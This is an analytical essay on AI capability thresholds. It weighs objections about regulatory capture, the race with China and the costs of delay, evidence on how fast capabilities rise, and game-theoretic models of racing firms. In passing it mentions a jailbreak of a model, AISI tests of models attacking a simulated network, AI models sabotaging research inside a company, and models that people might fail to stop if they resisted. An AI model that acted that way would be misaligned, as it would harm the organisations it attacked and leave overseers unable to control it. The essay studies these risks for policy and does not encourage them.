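The writer and technology activist Cory Doctorow suspects that AI companies would welcome a halt. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), he argues that the largest companies lose money on every new customer and lose more with each generation of models. He adds that because they cannot make it hard for customers to switch to a rival, their next best option is to eliminate the competition, which a moratorium could do for them. Dayen (2026), in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, likewise finds that slowing down would benefit Anthropic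 and OpenAI financially.

This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Rules can also favor large companies by accident. Testing and paperwork that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of a large company's $50 billion revenue, but half of a startup's $100 million. Frazier (2026) warns in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that high compliance costs and vague safety standards could concentrate power in the companies that already have it.

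In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the investor Ben Horowitz makes a related case, defending open models as critical for security, innovation and competition. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups, so he too has an interest in the outcome. Universities have a similar complaint. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) observes that they produced much of the research behind modern AI but have little access to the most advanced systems built on it.

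The charge counts against thresholds only if the rules burden challengers more than leaders. A threshold near the frontier may burden leaders more, because only a few rich companies can reach it. Frazier notes that California's and New York's laws apply certain provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but startups dispute that this spares them the extra burden.

Thresholds are harder to apply to open models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards after crossing a threshold, but a company that publishes the weights cannot stop users from removing them. A strict threshold could therefore ban an open model and permit an equally capable closed one. Supporters of thresholds have to accept that this could reduce competition. Their best reply is that an open model can help someone build a weapon even if it also increases competition.

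Companies' motives also do not determine who should write the rules. Karpf distrusts Anthropic's proposals as much as Doctorow does, but concludes that the industry cannot police itself and that the public should regulate it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators invited in by a company cannot. Doctorow does not oppose regulation either, and argues in *Regulating, fast and slow* (2026) that competition and enforcement strengthen each other. By that reasoning, a government worried about regulatory capture could both enforce thresholds and break up dominant companies.

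### The race with China

Another objection is that restraint helps whoever refuses to join in. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) attributes versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it. Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage. He also thinks a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moments, while one in a close race could not.

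China's response to Amodei's September essay supports the objection. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down (White, 2026, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). But China's minister of state security warned around the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party. His concerns included cyberattacks and biased information, so they may not extend to losing control of AI.

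The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a faster and more open race would shorten the most dangerous period, which is the one before AI matches people across a wide range of tasks. During that period, governments are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, with worse consequences as AI becomes more capable. Competition may also make developers more secretive, so a faster race might not have the openness Kreps also wants.

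The argument from rivalry is strongest if a threshold binds only one side, the other side is close enough to catch up, and being first brings a lasting advantage. A common threshold in American law would solve the problem of less careful American companies by binding them too. It would not bind Chinese companies, but the United States could use part of its lead to absorb the delay. If that lead is six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a 60-day waiting period that delayed superintelligence by 126 days would still leave almost two months. A longer delay would require China's agreement or a larger lead.

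In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a lead is worth. A slightly better model may not bring military dominance to a country that lacks factories, energy or engineers. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make up for those shortages.

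Fudenberg and Koh add a formal model to Rendall and colleagues' point that rivals may hold back if they would share the disaster. In the model, a catastrophe would cost two competing firms all their future profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but once it is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer stable because a firm can do better by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China.

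### What delay costs

If AI would cure diseases or make people much richer, slowing it down would also do harm. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) describes deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. The policy analyst Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, sees calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence as an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism.

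About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in twenty, delaying it by a year would result in about 3 million more deaths, equal to 0.04% of the people now alive. Counting only those now alive, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, as the most optimistic forecasts suggest, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. Supporters of thresholds can accept either figure if they think a year of safety research would lower the risk by much more. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that the research will fail, should oppose the delay.

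Delaying AI could also have an economic cost. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, and thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automated nearly everything that holds the economy back. If growth reached 5% one year later than it could have, incomes would be about 3% lower in every year after that than without the delay.

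But Jones expects this acceleration to take decades, because slow tasks that people still do will hold back the rest. A short delay to the best models would matter less if people in hospitals and factories were still learning to use the previous ones. Jones, who has since taken leave to work at Anthropic, also favors spending resources to reduce catastrophic risks.

The argument from delay succeeds only if the benefits would come from the models that a threshold would stop. Scientists could keep using models below the threshold, and a developer with adequate safeguards could continue above it. Delay would do much more harm if the safeguards took years to build, or if the threshold were so low that it stopped harmless models.

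Dayen raises a more immediate economic cost, because he thinks AI investment is all that props up the wider economy. But Yglesias points out in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. For example, electricians could build houses instead of data centers, although the change would take time and investors would lose money.

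### Where the objections conflict

These four arguments do not fit together well. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will suddenly escape human control. Doctorow doubts that it is intelligent at all, and in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* he calls worrying about intelligent AI a distraction at best. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be first because he expects AI to become extraordinarily powerful. If Doctorow is right, coming second in a race to superintelligence would do little harm. But defenses designed for ordinary software may not be enough against AI as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects.

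The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* tries to keep Narayanan and Kapoor's policies while rejecting their view of AI. It argues that because AI is so powerful, Western countries must not slow their defenses while their adversaries speed up their attacks. But the more dangerous AI is, the more reason there is to check that developers can control it.

Opponents of thresholds also disagree about whether companies should publish their models openly. Any model that an American company publishes is also available in China, so publishing it does little to preserve an American lead. Horowitz's firm argues in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that if American companies don't publish models, the world will build on Chinese technology. It reports that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools already use Chinese ones. A government could reasonably want the influence that comes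 from other countries building on American models, but it would have to share those models with its main rival.

The objections about capture and China are easier to reconcile, because a halt that covered every company would protect the leaders from challengers, while a halt in one country would help foreign rivals. The resilience and delay arguments conflict, because if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a few months' delay at the frontier would do little harm.

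### The position of the US administration

President Trump's administration mostly sides with those who want to win the AI race. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the administration's goal is American "dominance" in AI through rapid development and exports. After Congress declined to stop states from regulating AI, Trump tried to do so by executive order in December 2025. By March 2026 he had accepted some regulation on matters that worried voters, such as child safety and electricity prices.

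In September he rejected Amodei's call for pacing and insisted that winning came first. Leavy (2026) welcomed that response in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Later that month the administration signed voluntary safety commitments with leading companies.

It has also intervened far more forcefully than this position suggests. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *AI #173*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. The administration said it acted because of a jailbreak of Fable, which it had learned about from Amazon, and complained that Amodei had not taken the problem seriously enough.

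A government without thresholds may still stop a model, but developers cannot know in advance what will make the government act. Kapoor and Narayanan are especially wary of interventions that restrict companies before harm occurs, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass the normal process of making laws. A threshold passed by a legislature could still have the first two problems, but it would avoid the third. Opponents who fear arbitrary government power therefore have some reason to prefer a legislated threshold to a sudden order.

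### What critics propose instead

Liability would make developers pay for the harm their products cause, without restricting in advance what they may build. It works best when people can trace the harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transportation, where investigators can usually connect an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do. A self-driving car that hits someone resembles the transportation case, but a chatbot's contribution to a weapon is harder to trace if the maker also used two textbooks and advice from a friend.

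This uncertainty weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would prevent $100 million of harm, but victims can prove the cause in only one case in five. The company expects to pay $20 million in damages, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Liability can also discourage useful products if courts blame developers too readily, and victims cannot recover more than a company is worth.

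Defensive investment would protect the places where attacks cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend rewards for people who report software flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker might use to make a virus. They would also have trusted experts test whether AI can help them make dangerous compounds. These measures would also help against attackers who do not use AI, so the money would not be wasted if the threat from AI proved smaller than people fear.

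Frazier would gather more evidence before imposing strict rules, and would give AI laws an expiry date so that legislators have to check whether the laws work. But that evidence may arrive too late. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that almost three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and California's first frontier AI law, which mainly requires transparency. Expiry dates would suit thresholds too, since a limit chosen for today's models may be wrong for later ones.

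Export controls appeal to critics of thresholds who care most about China, because the controls slow a rival without slowing American developers. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest intervention, but doubt that such controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. A buyer in a restricted country may be unable to get the chips to train a leading model, but can download an open one a few months later.

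## Does danger rise suddenly or gradually?

The case for common thresholds rests on the premise that beyond some level of capability, a small further gain brings a disproportionate rise in harm. A model's ability, the harm it enables and people's awareness of either can each rise suddenly, but not necessarily together. Harm may jump while a model improves steadily, or people may suddenly notice an ability that models have had for a year. If harm jumps at some level of capability, a limit just below that level could prevent much of it, but if only awareness jumps, people need better tests more than they need a limit.

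### How steady improvement can bring a steep rise in harm

Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model must complete all of them to succeed. If the model completes each step 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 11% of the time, because 0.8 to the tenth power is 0.107. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Improving by about a fifth at each step therefore makes the model more than five times as likely to complete the attack.

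The table assumes that each new generation of models halves the failure rate at every step.

| Failure rate at each step | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 2.5% | 78 |

The rise is steep but has no sudden jump. Whether the model's reliability per step starts at 80% or 95%, one more percentage point raises its overall success rate by a little over a tenth of its current value.

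Attackers' decisions can create a sharper threshold. Suppose an attempt costs a criminal $1,000 and a success pays $10,000, so the attack is profitable on average only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. If the attack takes ten steps, the criminal would lose money on average at 79% reliability per step and make money at 80%. Criminals have different costs, though, so they would not all start at once.

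The example also leaves out second attempts. If a model notices its mistakes and gets two tries at each step, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 96%, and its overall success rate rises from 11% to 66%. A test that allows only one try could therefore make the steep part of the curve look further away than it is.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in its 32-step simulated attack, which Anterola and colleagues propose as a common test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, it averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. So a model that completed about a third more steps on average could sometimes finish an attack that the other model never did. But the simulated network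 had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so its success rate against a well-defended company could be much lower.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about a version of this arithmetic in 2022 and 2023. A group led by Jason Wei at Google had reported that some abilities, such as adding long numbers, were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. The group called these abilities emergent. If dangerous abilities emerged the same way, developers might get no warning from earlier models.

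Three Stanford researchers replied in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. A test that gives credit only for a fully correct ten-digit answer works like the ten-step attack, because the score can jump even as the model improves steadily at each digit. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

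This explains the jumps, but they can still be harmful. Harm often requires completing every step, just as a thief who opens nine of ten locks steals nothing. Testers can see the rise coming if they score each step separately. In AISI's simulation, no model completed the whole attack before Mythos Preview, but the average number of steps completed was already climbing.

Later models weakened the hope that one smooth curve would predict everything. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text right after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model could do far more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the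 frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The debate of 2022 and 2023 was mostly about the effects of making models larger, but much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning.

### What jumped in April 2026

Mythos Preview is the best recent evidence that a dangerous ability can rise suddenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

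Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered selected organizations up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily checked software, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

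Even in exploitation, the jump was limited to about seven months, since on the earlier trend a model of this strength would have arrived around November. That can still matter a great deal, because a hospital counting on six months to repair its systems would have had no time left. Todd cautions in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and may have resulted from an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic could not sustain.

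Cyber harm did not clearly jump along with AI's cyber abilities. In May, Google announced that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown software flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale. But in October, Stewart (2026) cited data in *The Epoch Brief* showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Critics of thresholds can attribute the flat trend to better defenses, but it is also consistent with supporters' view that Anthropic helped by restricting Mythos Preview and adding safeguards to Fable 5.

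Awareness of the danger probably jumped more than the danger itself. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a security researcher with early access to Mythos, who said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle for months or even years. The podcast host Rob Wiblin is undecided about whether people overstated the model's abilities, but he argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that society's response should depend on what the model can do and where the trend is heading, not on how far it surpasses the previous model. That is right for deciding which safeguards to add now, but the size of the jump also matters for deciding how early to add them next time.

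### How fast models are improving

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate.

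This does not show that progress sped up during 2026, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already found in January a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. The two analyses used different tasks, and the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks METR includes. Together they suggest fast, smooth exponential growth, with no natural point at which to set a threshold.

Smooth growth can still surprise people. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been from five to 66 hours.

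The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while one plausible error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would change the date at which models reach any given horizon by about four months.

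OpenAI's loss data look more like a sudden change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly catching up and may not last.

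Techkoll reports that two indices combining many capability tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, which can raise test scores without lowering the loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which goes further back, found that progress sped up on three of four measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Progress may have been steadier on tasks that are harder to check.

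Progress in ordinary work may also be slower than progress on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's method with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. Still, the gap is too large to assume that a model with a 20-hour horizon can do 20 hours of any kind of work, including criminal work.

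### When AI speeds up AI research

AI research is different from other dangerous abilities because it affects how soon models acquire the rest. Getting better at hacking doesn't bring a model any closer to being able to help make biological weapons, but speeding up AI research shortens the time to every other threshold because the model's successors may be better at both.

Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the ordinary pace. If AI doubles the pace and it then stays constant, developers reach the capability in 12 months. If research instead starts at the ordinary pace and doubles in speed after every six months' worth of progress, the four quarters of the work take six months, three months, six weeks and about three weeks, or just over 11 months in total. The arrival dates are similar, but the last quarter takes three months in the first case and about three weeks in the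 second. Models could improve smoothly by every technical measure and still pass the dangerous level before regulators had time to meet.

Whether danger rises suddenly or gradually depends on whether the feedback loop in AI research keeps strengthening. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models do more research work, more research work produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second stage could fail if extra AI researchers had to wait for the chips they need to run experiments. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that this bottleneck has not stopped the loop so far. Davidson thinks it still could later, and that the outcome "could go either way". Even without a self-sustaining acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two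 to three times faster.

Outsiders cannot check METR's finding closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times.

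In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the speedup. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Both companies may have sped up because they began large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. If so, each got a one-time boost, and there is no reason to expect another. METR thinks AI probably caused most of Anthropic's speedup, but the public evidence does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

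The loop could also start gradually. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. A threshold set at full automation could therefore be reached only after much of the acceleration had happened.

### A limit on a slope

The evidence mostly suggests that the danger from misuse rises gradually, with some sharp increases. There is much less evidence about loss of control, because tests of hacking and coding do not measure whether people could still stop a model that resisted them. That danger could rise suddenly, since people who failed to stop such a model might not get a second chance.

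Where danger rises gradually, an AI threshold resembles a speed limit. Driving at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, and a town chooses 50 as the limit by weighing accidents against travel time. Critics who call an AI threshold arbitrary are then partly right, but speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still make drivers safer.

The choice depends on values as well as measurements. In the table above, suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, each success does $500 million of damage, and each new generation of models brings $10 billion in benefits. A generation that cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20% adds about $5 billion in damage, so it is worthwhile. Going from 20% to 10% adds about $12 billion, so developers should stop at 20%. If each success did only $300 million of damage, they should not stop at all. A safeguard that blocked half the attempts would also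 let them continue. If-then commitments are based on this reasoning.

If danger rises gradually, a limit that is slightly too loose also allows only slightly too much harm. If danger rises suddenly, a limit set just past that rise allows a catastrophe. With a gradual rise, regulators could therefore start with a rough limit, require stronger safeguards in stages, and adjust the limit as they learn. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, works roughly this way. Developers would adopt a series of common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a particular milestone. No one would have to show that danger begins at a particular loss.

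The argument about competition also holds if danger rises gradually. A company that bears only part of the harm it causes will take more risk than society would choose. However, a government could instead make companies liable for the harm, which would discourage each additional bit of risk without setting a threshold. Supporters of thresholds then have to show that they work better than liability, as they may where the damage is too large for a company to pay for or too hard to trace.

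Automated AI research should have a stricter limit than its direct harm alone would justify. When danger rises gradually, regulators can correct a badly placed limit only if they have time to notice the mistake. Automation speeds up AI research, which shortens that time for every other danger.

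## Will competitors stop at a limit they know about?

Supporters of common thresholds doubt that companies in a race would stop at a limit just because they knew where it was. AI companies have never all agreed on where a dangerous level lies, so nobody can check this directly. The evidence comes from mathematical models of what self-interested competitors would do, and from experiments in which volunteers play simplified versions of the same games for money.

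### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between zero and some maximum, and then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's care is the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

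The teams may also dislike one another. At one extreme, a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works, and at the other, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams at the hostile extreme, with skill ranging from 0 to 2.

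| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all three rows. In the middle row, this effect can reverse if skill matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. Less hostility also reduces the danger; halving it between the two teams in the bottom row would lower the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

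Surprisingly, knowing rivals' skill adds danger. When everyone's skill is public, a leader that is far ahead can be careful, but a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front. For the teams in the table, the leader's care level equals its lead in skill, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader only 0.2 ahead chooses a care level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

This result depends on the highest score always winning, however small the lead, but real customers often stay with a slightly worse product. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study races in which a lead only improves a competitor's odds of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead counts for more. They also find that competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn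 they are close have more reason to cut corners. The leading American developers are only months apart, so the second effect may be stronger among them, but a lead of a few months does not determine who wins the market.

Neither model includes a level of capability below which AI is safe, so we can't learn from either whether competitors would stop at one. But the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cut precautions even though they know exactly how much danger each cut adds.

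### A threshold that both firms can see

Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the question because its two firms know exactly where the danger begins. Each firm can raise its capability at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capability levels.

The safety threshold is the highest capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do, so a racing firm always advances faster than it does. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold, but once the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives. The hazard may jump at the threshold and may keep rising as the frontier moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one crossed the threshold.

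Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. If the firm's capability is A and its rival's is B, its profit is e^(αA − βB), where α is larger than β. When both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β.

Suppose the threshold rises at 0.5, half the speed of a racing firm, and α − β is 0.1 a year. The firms discount future profits at 0.15 a year, and the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold, and each can race or pace (advance only as fast as the threshold does).

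If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.05 a year and they never face a disaster. Each firm is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow at 0.10 a year, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Each firm is worth 1 / (0.05 + hazard) times its current annual profit. Both firms are better off pacing if the hazard is above 0.05, which is roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year.

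What the firms will actually do depends on α and β separately. The table takes α as 0.3 and β as 0.2.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11.1 | 10 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 10 | Only pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that two cutoffs separate these cases. The lower is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 here, and the upper is (1 − g)α, which is 0.15, where g is the speed of the safety threshold.

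Below the lower cutoff, an agreement to pace cannot last. A firm that races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as it would if both firms raced. It also earns at least as much, because its rival cannot get ahead of it. Even a joint race would earn it more than pacing.

This suggests that a warning would not be enough to stop them. At a hazard rate of 0.04 per year, ten years of racing carries a 33% chance of disaster. Both firms know this and know where the threshold is, but they cross it because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted the losses to everyone else.

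### When both firms would rather pace

At a hazard of 0.10, each firm is worth a third less if both race than if both pace. But each firm controls only its own speed, so they may still race.

Suppose the firms are equally advanced and one expects the other to race. If it slows down alone, it faces the same chance of disaster, because its rival crosses the threshold anyway, and it also loses profits to that rival. So it races too.

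A firm with a lead has more influence. It can pace itself by holding the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up, which removes the hazard of 0.10 during that time. But each year of pacing leaves the leader half a unit of capability behind where it would have been. This lowers its later profits by a proportion of about 0.15, which is more than it gains from the extra safety. If the rival also paces, its slower progress offsets 0.10 of this loss. The remaining loss of 0.05 is smaller than the safety gain, so pacing is worthwhile.

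Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival always races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. A public agreement might move them from racing to pacing, even without fines, because a firm that trusts its rival to pace wants to do the same. Below the lower cutoff, an agreement would need penalties.

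Faster safety research also makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the firms would give up less by staying at it, and the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06. Permanent racing would then no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10.

However, firms may learn about the threshold too late. If they are level and already above it, pausing means waiting for safety research to catch up, and they face the hazard the whole time. In the example with a hazard of 0.10, they prefer to pause only if the wait is shorter than about three years and three months. If it is longer, they prefer to keep racing and take the profits while they last. A threshold may therefore restrain firms much less if they adopt it after passing it than if they had adopted it earlier.

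### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has always been able to see its rival's capability. AI companies often use a model internally for months before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. When the rival finds out, it starts racing too, but the cheating firm keeps its lead.

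Pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 0.10, the firms could tolerate a delay of nearly six years. If the hazard were 0.06, so that pacing was only slightly better than racing, they could tolerate only about one year. Fiercer competition also shortens the delay they could tolerate. If α were 1.1 and β were 1, profits would still grow at 0.1 when both firms raced, but each firm would gain far more from a lead. At a hazard of 0.10, the firms could then tolerate a delay of about ten months.

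Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, however, information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in that paper choose their precautions only once, so they can use the information only to decide how far to cut them. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond later, so a firm that sees its rival speeding up can punish it. Real companies make new choices all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect.

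Its other assumptions make it easier for companies to stop. There are only two firms, and both know where the threshold is, how large the hazard beyond it is, and that staying below it is perfectly safe. In the version with hidden progress, an AI model also creates no danger until the firm deploys it, which leaves out models that sabotage research inside the company. If firms sometimes race past the threshold even under these conditions, companies that disagree about where the danger starts are unlikely to stop more reliably.

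### How much danger comes from the contest

Companies have an incentive to go too fast because they compete for a prize and each bears only part of the harm it risks. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper's model has no threshold, because the danger rises smoothly with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up.

Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Getting there early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all.

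When the three laboratories race, each spends half its computing power on capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the best share for all three together would allow only 0.06%, which is close to a halt. They would then finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. A rule that could delay the finish by no more than a year could at best lower the chance to 47%.

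Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Ending the contest, so that the prize no longer depended on speed, would cut the chance of catastrophe to 12% and remove 91% of the added risk. But if each laboratory first took full account of the harm its own speed could cause, the chance would fall to 33%, and ending the contest after that would remove only 39% of the added risk. The order matters because the contest and the laboratories' disregard for harm strengthen each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm treats the prize as if it were three times as valuable. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes 65% of the added risk to the contest.

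These percentages depend on how dangerous AI is. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest would account for 69% of the added risk when removed first and 20% when removed second, or 44% on average, so the other cause would matter more. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's judgment and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race that fast, but it cannot show that real companies race because of the contest.

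Gan also calculates what happens if only one of the three laboratories follows the rule. Its two rivals reduce their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

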